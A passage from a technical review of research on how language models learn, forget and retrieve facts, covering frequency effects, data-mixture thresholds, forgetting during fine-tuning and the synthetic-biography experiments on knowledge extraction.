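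Both results suggest that the model had lost access to these facts. Repeated training on one answer may have taught it to give that answer to almost any question, much as the shared shift makes the answers in the new data more likely. But the researchers didn't test for such a shift or show that the forgotten facts could be recovered. The old statements could also have kept a high log probability partly because the later training statements were written in a similar style.

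The advantage of varied examples may also come simply from smaller changes to the weights. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of updates on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for this difference. They tested whether the updates for successive facts interfered because they acted on overlapping directions in the input. A penalty that reduced this overlap by more than half barely changed accuracy on earlier facts, which was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it.

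Teaching the model twenty new facts with varied examples still lowered its average score on a small set of unrelated tests from 81.0% to 62.3%. Some of its failures on old facts may therefore reflect a general loss of ability.

### Falling loss and falling recall

A model can also lose the ability to answer questions about text it is still training on. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued training a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on recent versions of 100 Wikipedia pages. After each pass through the pages, they asked the model questions about them and scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contained.

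Over 100 passes, the model's perplexity, which rises and falls with the average loss, decreased and then levelled off. The average recall score peaked at about 37–38% between passes 3 and 5, then fell to 20–23%. The paper's other results imply that the recall score was about 30% before this training, so it ended lower than it started.

The loss can fall while accuracy on the questions declines, because memorizing the pages is enough to reduce the loss, but answering the questions requires knowledge the model can extract. New documents replacing old ones can't explain the decline, since every page appears in every pass. Updates that improve next-word prediction on these pages can still damage other associations or the model's ability to answer questions.

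Accuracy on multiple-choice tests of unrelated skills supports the second possibility. It fell from 50% to below 30%, close to guessing, within the first ten passes. The model had originally learned to follow instructions, but the new training consisted only of plain documents, so it may have retained some facts that it could no longer give in a usable answer. Mousavi and colleagues interpret the decline as a failure to consolidate new knowledge, but their tests don't distinguish this from a loss of access.

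Recall was also unstable in larger models trained on about 9,000 documents for ten passes. With the same training method, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model improved sharply and then declined, while an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model fluctuated around its original score. Penalising changes from the original model's predictions protected unrelated skills but prevented almost all learning. In all these experiments, the researchers updated only a small set of added weights in the attention layers, so training all the weights might give different results.

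### Forgetting when old and new data stay mixed

These experiments show what can happen when training moves to a narrow new dataset. The biography, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 experiments used fine-tuning, and the random-sequence models were switched to a completely different dataset. The Wikipedia experiment used the same objective as pretraining, but only on a small set of pages. Ordinary pretraining, by contrast, mixes many subjects and kinds of text in every batch, and common facts keep reappearing.

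Mixing should make a sudden collapse less likely. If the correct answers in a batch are spread over the whole vocabulary, their errors have less in common, and much of the shared push should cancel. In the closest comparison, a transformer with MLP layers was fine-tuned on new people whose attributes came from both halves of the range, and its recall of the old facts was still 94% after 1,000 updates.

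Repeated exposure to common facts may also give rare ones some protection. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* tested this in its simplest model by replaying 16 of 128 old facts during fine-tuning. At its lowest, recall of the other old facts was 50% with replay and 17% without. By the end, the benefit was small, at 62% compared with 54%. Replaying some facts counteracted the shared shift but did little to stop the gradual damage to others.

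That gradual damage is probably the more important kind for a rare fact during pretraining, because the model can train on billions of tokens about other things before it sees the fact again. It would fit the slow part of the forgetting curve that Chang and colleagues measured. But they didn't test whether the model had lost the content or only access to it, so part of the rapid early drop may have been reversible.

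## How frequency and data mixture decide which facts are learned

The longer a model goes without seeing a fact, the more it loses of what it had learned about it. As we would expect from this, models know common facts better than rare ones. It is harder to establish how much of the difference comes from frequency itself, because common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

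In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' answers with the models' training data. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining data. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then asked models of different sizes thousands of trivia and search questions.

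The largest model, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. On questions with over 100,000 such documents, it was more than four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version.

These counts are rough. Of 300 sampled documents that the researchers read, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained some relevant information. Counting only one of the two entities works less well. Accuracy also rises with single-entity counts, but this relationship disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents.

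Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions whose facts appeared in the fewest documents, and so did language models when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Common facts could still be easier to guess without the text.

To test for a causal link, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. For the second run, they took 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document that mentioned both the question's entity and the answer's entity, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents but hardly changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

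The models therefore learned these answers from the deleted documents. But the experiment compares training on all the documents with training on none, so it doesn't show how accuracy would change if the number of documents fell from 10,000 to 100. It also doesn't show whether 100 copies of one document would work as well as 100 different ones.

Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated from BLOOM's results on rare facts and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. This projection varies only the model's size, so it is a poor guide to later systems. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, which is a reason to treat the projection with caution, although they used different facts and a different test.

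### Facts gained and lost during training

Document counts for a finished model don't show when it learned a fact or whether it learned others and later lost them. To study this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia for one to six passes. They also recorded which entities appear in each chunk of text, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, so they could find every training update in which a given pair of entities appeared.

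PopQA is a set of questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. The number of chunks that mention both the subject and the answer predicted the models' accuracy on these questions better than the number that mention either one. It also predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views, a common substitute for frequency. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks.

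Every 20,000 updates, the researchers tested the 1-billion-parameter model on questions about each fact. They counted a fact as learned if the model had failed on it at the previous check and now answered at least one question about it correctly, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. For each interval between checks, they grouped the facts by how often they had appeared in the training data during that interval.

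The model learned and forgot frequent facts at higher rates than rare ones. Across the intervals, it forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that appeared between 1 and 10 times. Accuracy alone would not show this turnover, because it changes only by the difference between the facts gained and lost.

The forgetting rate is also misleading on its own, since a model can only forget what it knows. The percentages appear to be shares of all the facts in a group, whether or not the model knew them. Some invented numbers show why this matters:

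| | Frequent facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Known at the start | 600 | 40 |
| Learned | 100 | 30 |
| Forgotten | 50 | 20 |
| Known at the end | 650 | 50 |
| Forgotten, as a share of the group | 5% | 2% |
| Forgotten, as a share of known facts | 8% | 50% |

In this example, the model forgets a larger share of all frequent facts than of all rare facts, but a fact it already knows is six times as likely to be forgotten if it is rare. The result from Gottesman and colleagues is therefore compatible with frequent facts being less likely to be forgotten once learned.

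Some of the measured turnover may also come from small changes in probability. If the right answer and a wrong one are almost equally probable, a slight shift can reverse their order, and the fact counts as learned or forgotten although the weights have barely changed. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and checked whether the model repeated it. Models did so more often when they had alternately got the fact right and wrong during training, and also when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together.

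Frequency didn't fully determine when the model learned a fact. The share of facts learned peaked in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. It also peaked then for questions about countries, but one interval earlier for questions about religion.

### Frequency and the form of storage

Frequency is also related to how a model represents a relation. In some relations, a single linear function takes the model from any subject to its attribute:

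o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the attribute. The matrix W and vector b are the same for every subject. The approximation works much better for some relations than for others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines whether frequency explains the difference.

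For each of 24 relations, they estimated W and b from eight examples, then used the resulting function to change the model's answers. For instance, to change the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, they used the function to calculate a change to the vector for "Miles Davis". The causality score is the share of these edits that work. A high score means that the same function works across the relation's subjects.

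In the OLMo models, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and attributes appeared together in the training data. Scores were consistently above 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B.

The study covered eight OLMo checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations that were already past the threshold at the first checkpoint tended to have high scores there too. The amount of training alone doesn't explain this pattern, because all relations have had the same amount at any one checkpoint. But frequent relations may also be more regular, and the study didn't vary frequency independently.

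Accuracy and linearity usually rise together, but not always. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for this relation was just 44%. The model might have stored these facts more individually or used a nonlinear function. The method may also have failed to find a linear function that exists.

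For the relation between foods and their countries of origin, the order was reversed at one point in training, when the causality score was 65% and accuracy was 42%. A model can apparently develop a shared way of reading out a relation before it knows most of the individual facts.

These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't imply that a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn one fact. Merullo and colleagues used the quality of the linear function to estimate how often an attribute occurred in the training data, and about 70% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. Their estimates of how often a particular subject and attribute occurred together were barely better than guessing the average.

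### More appearances usually mean more variety

A fact that appears 10,000 times on the web is found in news reports, encyclopedias and quizzes, so it comes in many wordings, next to many related facts, and sometimes as a question with its answer. Each of these features could improve a model's answers, and the deletion experiment removed all of them at once.

The Wikipedia models provide some evidence that the way a fact appears in the text matters. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, those the model answered correctly had both entities named explicitly in a larger share of their appearances. Gottesman and colleagues didn't change the text to test whether explicit naming caused the difference.

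The counting method may be part of the explanation. The counting program used the whole article to identify indirect mentions, but the model processed each chunk separately. If a chunk refers to a player only as "he" and his name is in the previous chunk, the chunk counts as an appearance of the fact, but the model can't learn anything about the name from it.

Controlled experiments provide better evidence that the number of exposures matters in itself. In the injection experiments on OLMo, each word-for-word repetition of a passage raised the probability the model gave to its content. But even synthetic biographies don't completely separate the number of exposures from the variety of wording. If each attribute has 20 training templates and the program draws one at random each time, 10 exposures contain about 8 different wordings on average, and 32 contain about 16.

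### Uneven frequencies in the biography experiments

Zucchet and colleagues changed how often each invented person appeared and measured the effect on learning. They ranked the people and drew person i with a probability proportional to i^(−α). When α is 0, everyone appears equally often, and as it increases, training concentrates on fewer people. In their standard run of about 2 million biographies of 64,000 people, the formula gives these expected numbers of appearances:

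| α | Most frequent person | Person in the middle | Rarest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 22,900 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | 176,000 | 5 | 3 |

Uneven frequencies shortened the plateau, the stage when the model has learned which attributes are common but almost nothing about individuals. This is probably because the model can learn attention patterns from a small group of people who appear often, then reuse them for everyone else. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. Higher values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the most frequent people.

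After the plateau, uneven frequencies are a disadvantage. The final score counts every person equally, so overall progress eventually depends on how quickly the model learns about the rarest people. With α at 0.7, these people appear less than a third as often as they would with equal frequencies.

The distribution that gives the best final result therefore depends on how much of the training run the plateau takes up. The best distribution was more uneven when there were more people in the data or training was shorter. Showing a small group of "celebrities" more often than everyone else had a similar benefit.

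Changing the distribution during training can avoid much of this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues first trained the model on a subset of the people, which shortened the plateau, and then on everyone equally. When the population was large, this "warm-up" left the model with more knowledge than either equal frequencies throughout or the best fixed power law.

The best warm-ups for large populations used a large subset for a long time, so the gain might have come simply from concentrating on fewer people. To check this, the researchers trained a model on only 83,000 of the 128,000 people for the whole run. It recalled 97.7% of those people's attributes, or 63.3% of the full population's. The model with a warm-up recalled 94.9% of the full population's attributes, so it had learned much more about the people outside the initial subset.

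This experiment shows that the order of exposures can matter as well as their number. It is unclear whether a warm-up would help much in ordinary pretraining, because a large model learns to recall many common facts early in training, and a warm-up can only save time the model would otherwise spend on a plateau.

### Thresholds in mixed data

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and only a small part comes from sources dense with facts. Wikipedia, for example, supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens for OLMo 2. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) studies how the share of such a source affects what a model learns from it, using Pythia models of different sizes trained on synthetic biographies mixed with web text.

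A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people, learned almost nothing about those people when the biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the data. Above 30%, accuracy began to rise steadily. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people had near-zero accuracy when the biographies made up 30% or less of the data, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Increasing model size while keeping the share of biographies constant produced an equally sudden rise in accuracy.

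Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the small model's accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens and about 3,000 appearances of each person. A simple lack of capacity can't explain this, because the biographies contain roughly 15 million bits of facts and a model of this size could hold about 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

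The shortage of variety doesn't explain it either. Each attribute had only five sentence templates, so the model had seen all of them many times on both sides of the threshold. (The researchers tested the model on the same templates, so their accuracy scores don't distinguish extractable knowledge from memorization.)

### Why a small change can have a large effect

Gu and colleagues attribute the thresholds to competition for capacity. They compare a fully trained model to someone packing a knapsack, who makes the best use of limited space by taking the items with the most value per unit of volume. For a model, the value of storing something is how much it reduces the average training loss.

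Let r be the share of biographies in the data and m the capacity already used for web text. If the loss on web text is C + A·m^(−β), where C, A and β are constants, one more unit of capacity reduces the overall loss by about

(1 − r) · Aβ · m^(−β−1) if it goes to web text

r · p if it goes to the biographies

where p is the probability that a given position in the biographies calls for a particular fact. The value of extra capacity for web text declines as the model learns the most useful patterns. The value for biographies stays constant until the model has stored every fact, because all the facts are equally frequent.

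Suppose the biographies describe 200,000 people, with 50 bits of facts per person and 100 tokens per biography. Storing all 10 million bits would save 0.5 bits per biography token, or 0.05 for each million bits. Suppose also that the loss on web text is C + 20/√m, with m in millions of bits. If biographies are 10% of the data, the next million bits of capacity reduce the overall loss by these amounts:

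| Capacity used for web text (millions of bits) | Saving on web text | Saving on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 148 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The best allocation for a model with a capacity of 148 million bits is to use all of it for web text and learn none of the biographies. A model with 158 million bits, only 7% more, should learn all of them. The share of biographies in the training data has a similar effect. A model with 120 million bits should learn none of them when their share is 13.2% and all of them when it is 14.8%.

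This argument also explains why longer training might not help. With more training, a model sees each fact more times, but the fact's share of the average loss stays the same. Chang and colleagues propose a learnability threshold that also depends on how often a fact appears rather than on its total number of appearances, but they attribute the failure to learn to forgetting between exposures.

The capacity argument implies that the minimum frequency for learning a fact should fall in proportion to 1/M^(β+1), where M is the model's capacity. Gu and colleagues tested this by dividing 10,000 people into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and finding the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped under 80%. This minimum frequency was inversely proportional to model size to the power of 1.15, close to the exponent of 1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text. Doubling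 a model's size therefore more than halved the frequency it needed.

The theory describes the best possible model of a given capacity, which gradient descent may not find. The experiments also can't distinguish facts a model would never learn from facts it would learn extremely slowly. As the share of biographies fell, the number of updates needed to reach 40% accuracy grew faster than an exponential curve fitted to the results at higher shares.

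Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so a model should reach their thresholds at different points. Average accuracy over many facts can therefore rise smoothly, as BLOOM's did, even if each fact has a sharp threshold. Gu and colleagues found that, in three families of open models, the page views needed for 60% accuracy on PopQA generally fell as a power of model size. This is weaker evidence because page views only approximate how often a fact appears in the training data.

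The thresholds matter for developers who test data sources on small models before training a large one, because a small model may learn nothing from a source that would be useful to a larger model.

### Making each fact more frequent

If frequency is what matters, a model might learn more facts from a smaller source, because each remaining fact would appear more often. Gu and colleagues tested this by discarding biographies at random while keeping their overall share of the data fixed. The 410-million-parameter model gave these results on the full population of 1.28 million:

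| Biographies kept | Accuracy on the full population | Implied accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.5% | 94% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% | 71% |
| 62.5% | Near zero | Near zero |

(The last column assumes that the model knew nothing about the discarded people.) These results are strong evidence that frequency has a causal effect, because the biographies used the same templates in every run and made up the same share of the training text.

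The researchers also continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. Discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. They then kept all the biographies and added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation. When these entries added 30% to the total length of the biographies, facts appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. The model learned very few facts without these changes, however, and the compact format may have made facts easier to learn as well as more frequent.

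### Text with nothing to learn

In the mixtures that Gu and colleagues studied, web text competes for capacity because it contains useful patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li instead tested text from which a model could learn almost nothing useful. One eighth of the tokens came from biographies of the people they wanted the model to learn about, and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once.

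They kept the number of exposures to each useful fact at 100 by training eight times as long. Even so, the model's capacity for those facts fell by up to a factor of 20. Their results correspond to roughly these capacities in bits per parameter:

| Exposures to each useful fact | Other text | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1 |
| 100 | 100 million people | 0.05 |
| 300 | 100 million people | 0.3 |
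| 600 | 100 million people | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 million people | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 people, repeated often | 1 |
| 100 | 100 million people, useful text marked | 0.5 |
| 300 | 100 million people, useful text marked | 1 |

The same amount of highly repetitive text did no harm, so the amount of other text can't be the whole explanation. Competition for capacity doesn't explain the drop in learned facts well either. Storing facts about people who almost never reappear would barely reduce the training loss, so an ideal model would leave them out. Results also improved with more exposures, which suggests that the useless text mainly slowed learning.

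One possible reason is interference. Each unfamiliar biography pushes the weights towards random answers for a new name, which can damage similar associations. Another possible reason is that when most people in the training data are unfamiliar, the model predicts better by spreading probability over many answers for any name it hasn't clearly learned to recognise. This would slow its learning of the useful biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test either explanation.

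Both explanations would help explain why marking the useful text worked so well. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography raised capacity after 100 exposures from a twentieth to half of what it was without the other text. The model had to learn for itself that the token marked useful text. It could then use the token to predict when confident answers were likely to be right, and the token could also have made the vectors for useful names less similar to the others.

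Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get the same effect by adding a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, to the start of each document. They tested an artificial token instead of real domain names, and their useful and useless texts had the same format. On the web, style and subject often already indicate where a text comes from, so useless text may do less damage and adding a marker may help less.

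## When a stored fact can be extracted by a question

A model that has seen a fact often enough to store it may still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with their 100,000 invented people and found that whether the model can answer depends heavily on how the training text presents each person.

They trained a model from scratch on biographies of all the people, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of them, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same six questions about the other half. Fine-tuning teaches the model what the questions mean, but the answers about the second half can come only from the biographies. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the attribute exactly.

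### Accurate recitation, wrong answers

In the basic condition, each person had one biography, with six sentences in a fixed order and the full name only in the first. The model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, read each biography about 540 times. By then, it could predict the attributes in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but after fine-tuning it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half correctly.

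Even this figure overstates how much the model could extract. The model got 33% of the birth dates right, which accounts for 5.5 of the 9.7 points, and the birth date was always the first attribute after the name. Always answering New York for the city of work would account for another 2.3 points, because many of the companies have their headquarters there.

More capacity and more training didn't solve the problem. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, failed in the same way. Forgetting during fine-tuning doesn't explain the failure, because results improved only slightly when the researchers kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights.

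Changing the biographies made a much larger difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Every condition had the same number of training updates, so extra exposures can't explain the improvement. With five versions, the model read each one only about 108 times. The second row shows that variation between people isn't enough, because accuracy was even lower when sentence order varied between people but each person still had only one biography. This is probably because the birth date no longer always followed the name.

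### What identifies the person

A weight matrix that works as an associative memory stores each value under a key. An invented biography shows why a model might choose a key that is useless for answering questions. Suppose that the only text about Anya is this:

> Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. She grew up in Princeton. She earned her degree at MIT. She studied Communications. She works at Meta Platforms.

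To predict "Meta", the model needs something that identifies Anya. Her name would work, but so would her birth date and birthplace together. With 67,200 possible dates and 200 possible cities, there are 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so fewer than 1% share both with anyone else. The wording is almost as distinctive. With about 50 templates per sentence, the first four sentences can follow any of 5.7 million combinations.

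The model can therefore store "Meta" under a key made up of the earlier attributes, the earlier phrases or both. This reduces the training loss just as well as storing it under her name. But the question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only the name, so it doesn't supply that key.

Now suppose that the model also reads these versions:

> Anya Briar Forger has a job at Meta Platforms. Her subject was Communications. She was born on October 2, 1996. She took her degree at MIT. Her childhood home was in Princeton.

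> Anya Briar Forger majored in Communications. She works at Meta Platforms. She grew up in Princeton. She was born on October 2, 1996. Her degree is from MIT.

In the first of these, only the name comes before the employer. In the second, the major also comes before it, but the birth date and birthplace don't. The name is the only identifying information before "Meta" in all three biographies, so a key based on the name works every time. With five random orders, about 60% of people have at least one biography in which the employer is the first attribute.

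Changing only the wording or only the order helps less than changing both. If only the wording changes, the birth date and birthplace still come before the employer in all five versions, and if only the order changes, the same phrases are repeated in each one.

### Probing a biography and a name

To find out which information the models used, Allen-Zhu and Li trained two kinds of probe on their internal vectors. The first, which they call P-probing, tests how early in a biography the model has each attribute available:

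1. They froze the pretrained model, except for a small adjustment to its embeddings, and gave it a biography.
2. They took the final layer's vector at six positions, each just before one of the attributes.
3. At each position, they trained linear classifiers to predict all six attributes, including those that came later in the text.
4. They tested the classifiers on people they had not used to train them.

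The first of these positions comes after words such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on", before any attribute has appeared. A classifier that can predict her employer at that position must rely on information the model has retrieved from her name.

With one biography per person in the standard order, the classifiers identified the employer about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the position just before the employer, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five wordings in random orders, accuracy was nearly 100% for all six attributes from the first position onwards.

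In the second method, Q-probing, the researchers gave the model only a person's full name, without the biography. They placed the name between a start marker and an end marker and trained linear classifiers on the final layer's vector at the end marker. Across the sets of biographies, the classifiers' accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the fine-tuned models answered correctly.

These results fit the recall circuit found in models trained on ordinary text, which builds up many attributes at the end of the subject's name. A model trained on a single wording of each biography can recite it without building up most of the attributes there. A linear probe could miss information stored in a more complex form, but also allowing changes to the model's attention matrices didn't significantly improve P-probing.

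Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the order of attributes creates these dependencies. They always put the birth date before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work, but shuffled the order of the three pairs. The classifiers predicted the second attribute in a pair much better once the model had read the first. A birth date doesn't determine a birth city in these data, so the model must have learned the connection separately for each person. The effect was weaker but still present when each person had five biographies.

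Attributes can also become attached to the wrong words even when they don't appear in a fixed order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model similar to BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. It could often answer questions about birth dates and majors, but mostly failed on attributes whose words predict one another. In "Bellevue, WA", the model can predict the city from the state and the state from the city, so training does less to connect either with the person.

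### The celebrity effect

Varied text about other people can make it easier to extract facts about a person who has only one biography. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on biographies of two groups of 100,000 people. Each person in the first group, the "celebrities", had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders. Each person in the second, the "minority", had one biography with its sentences in random order. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities and tested it on questions about the minority.

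Accuracy on the minority was 86.8% with the celebrities and 4.4% without them, although the minority's own biographies were the same in both cases. In a more realistic version, where a LLaMA model wrote the biographies, adding the celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the minority instead of the celebrities made little difference, so the improvement came from the pretraining text. Both probes also showed that the minority's attributes were more closely tied to their names when the celebrities were included.

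Training on five varied biographies of each celebrity helps the model answer questions about people with only one biography, probably because it uses the same weights to process every biography. The varied biographies make it useful to store attributes under names, and the model then applies the same procedure to everyone else. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, attention patterns learned from frequently mentioned people also seemed to help with other people.

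The effect depends on how similar the two groups' biographies are. It was weaker when the minority's biographies followed the standard order but the celebrities' did not, and when only the minority's biographies repeated the full name in each sentence. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the celebrity biographies with varied, ordinary text from Wikipedia and books. The model learned more English but still had difficulty answering questions about the minority.

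### Mixing questions into training

Including questions in pretraining can also teach a model to store people's attributes under their names. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from scratch on a mix of everyone's biographies and questions about half of the people. Each person had only one biography, in the standard order. The model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, compared with 9.7% when the questions came after pretraining.

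The model learned in an unusual order. It first became accurate on the questions in its training data, then on the biographies of the same people, then on other people's biographies, and last on questions about those other people. The training questions identify people only by name, so the model must connect these people's attributes with their names. It can then do the same with the other biographies, much as it does in the celebrity experiment.

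This result doesn't show that a few questions in a web corpus would be enough. Questions supplied 80% of the training tokens in this experiment, and a larger share produced better results. For comparison, only 2% of the original LLaMA model's training tokens came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Mixed training could also improve results much less when the biographies were varied, because fine-tuning alone then worked well.

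Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues studied why the order of training matters in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned three pretrained models, each with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, on standard-order biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. Accuracy on questions about the other half was more than 38 percentage points higher when the models trained on biographies and questions together than when they trained on the biographies first and the questions second. The models stored the biographies well under both methods, so the difference was mainly in extraction.

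These models had already been trained on large amounts of varied text about real people, yet they still had difficulty extracting the new facts after two-stage training. Like the test with Wikipedia and books, this suggests that training on other text doesn't automatically make new facts extractable.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing what the two methods minimise. If L_bio is the loss on biographies and L_qa is the loss on questions, then

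mixed training minimises L_bio + L_qa

two-stage training minimises L_bio, then L_qa

The model predicts Anya's employer from one vector when it reads her biography and from another when it reads a question about her. In mixed training, the biography and question losses act on the same weights throughout, which encourages the two vectors to be similar. In two-stage training, the first stage has no question loss, so nothing in that stage encourages the model to form a biography vector that a question could also produce.

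The researchers measured the similarity between the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Recall usually failed below a certain similarity. For people's jobs in the LLaMA model, 76% of the vector pairs were above this threshold after mixed training, but only 20% were after two-stage training.

They also compared the gradients of the two losses with respect to these vectors, which show how each loss would change them. In mixed training, the gradients' similarity was about 0.8 to 1.0 for facts that the model later recalled correctly. In two-stage training, the gradients diverged during the first stage. They became more alike once the second stage introduced questions, but their similarity stayed below 0.7.

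These measurements are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method itself produces some of the link between similarity and recall. Before comparing the vectors, the researchers projected them onto a smaller set of directions, chosen partly to make the differences between vectors vary more when recall failed than when it succeeded.

In another test, which avoids this problem, they trained a single linear readout to predict the attribute and applied it to both vectors. After two-stage training, the readout could often predict the attribute from the biography vector but not from the question vector. So the two vectors differ in a way that matters for the answer, although the test doesn't establish that the gradients caused the difference.

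As in the probing experiments, the two-stage model depended more on words that a question wouldn't contain. The researchers shortened a biography to the name and the phrase that introduces the job, such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". After mixed training, a classifier reached 81.6% of the accuracy it had with the full preceding text, compared with only 47.8% after two-stage training.

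### Which facts to use for fine-tuning

Even when a model has connected a fact with the right name, fine-tuning can make the fact harder to extract. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that models answer factual questions better after fine-tuning on questions about well-known facts than on questions about obscure ones, even if all the answers are true and all the facts occurred in pretraining.

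In their most controlled test, the researchers selected questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answer was the most common one for its type (the USA, soccer or actor). They fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the half with the more popular subjects and another copy on the half with the less popular ones, so both copies saw the same kinds of questions and the same three answers. They then tested both copies on questions with other answers.

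The model fine-tuned on popular subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, and the one fine-tuned on obscure subjects answered 37.4%. Without any fine-tuning, the model scored 20.1%, so it learned something useful about the task even from obscure examples. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the questions, so the difference between them came from the less popular ones.

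Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a one-layer transformer that reads two tokens, one for the subject and one for the question. Each token contributes a score for every possible answer, weighted by how much attention it gets. During fine-tuning, the push towards the subject is proportional to

(y − p) · (u_subject − u_question)

Here u_subject and u_question are the two tokens' lists of scores, p is the list of the model's probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for every other answer. Attention shifts towards whichever token supports the correct answer more strongly.

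Suppose a question about someone's occupation gives "actor" a score of 2 and "chemist" a score of 0, because actors are common in the data. A famous actor's name gives "actor" a score of 6, so training on that person shifts attention towards names. An obscure actor's name gives "actor" a score of only 1, so the model can reduce its loss by putting more attention on the question, which favours "actor" for everyone. Since all questions about occupations share the same question token, this shift affects the model's answers about everyone's occupation.

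The next table shows the effect on two chemists. The famous one's name gives "chemist" a score of 6, and the obscure one's name gives it a score of 3:

| Chemist | Attention to the name | Score for "chemist" | Score for "actor" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 | Chemist |
| Famous | 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | Chemist |
| Obscure | 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 | Chemist |
| Obscure | 30% | 0.9 | 1.4 | Actor |

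The weights that store the obscure chemist's occupation are the same in both cases, but the model gives the wrong answer when it attends less to the name. This would explain why the choice of training questions mattered most for test questions about less popular subjects. Ghosal and colleagues found that the real LLaMA model attended more to the subject after fine-tuning on popular subjects. They didn't change the attention directly, so the finding supports the explanation without proving it.

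The same pattern appeared in ordinary question sets and in a second model, Mistral-7B. For history questions from the MMLU benchmark, the researchers used the pretrained model's loss to estimate how familiar each fact was. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the more familiar half gave 61.4% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for the less familiar half and 58.8% for the whole set. On two other question sets, fine-tuning on a random half worked only slightly worse than fine-tuning on the most popular half. The theory predicts this too, because popular examples counteract the shift that obscure ones cause.

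### Whether rare facts are harder to extract

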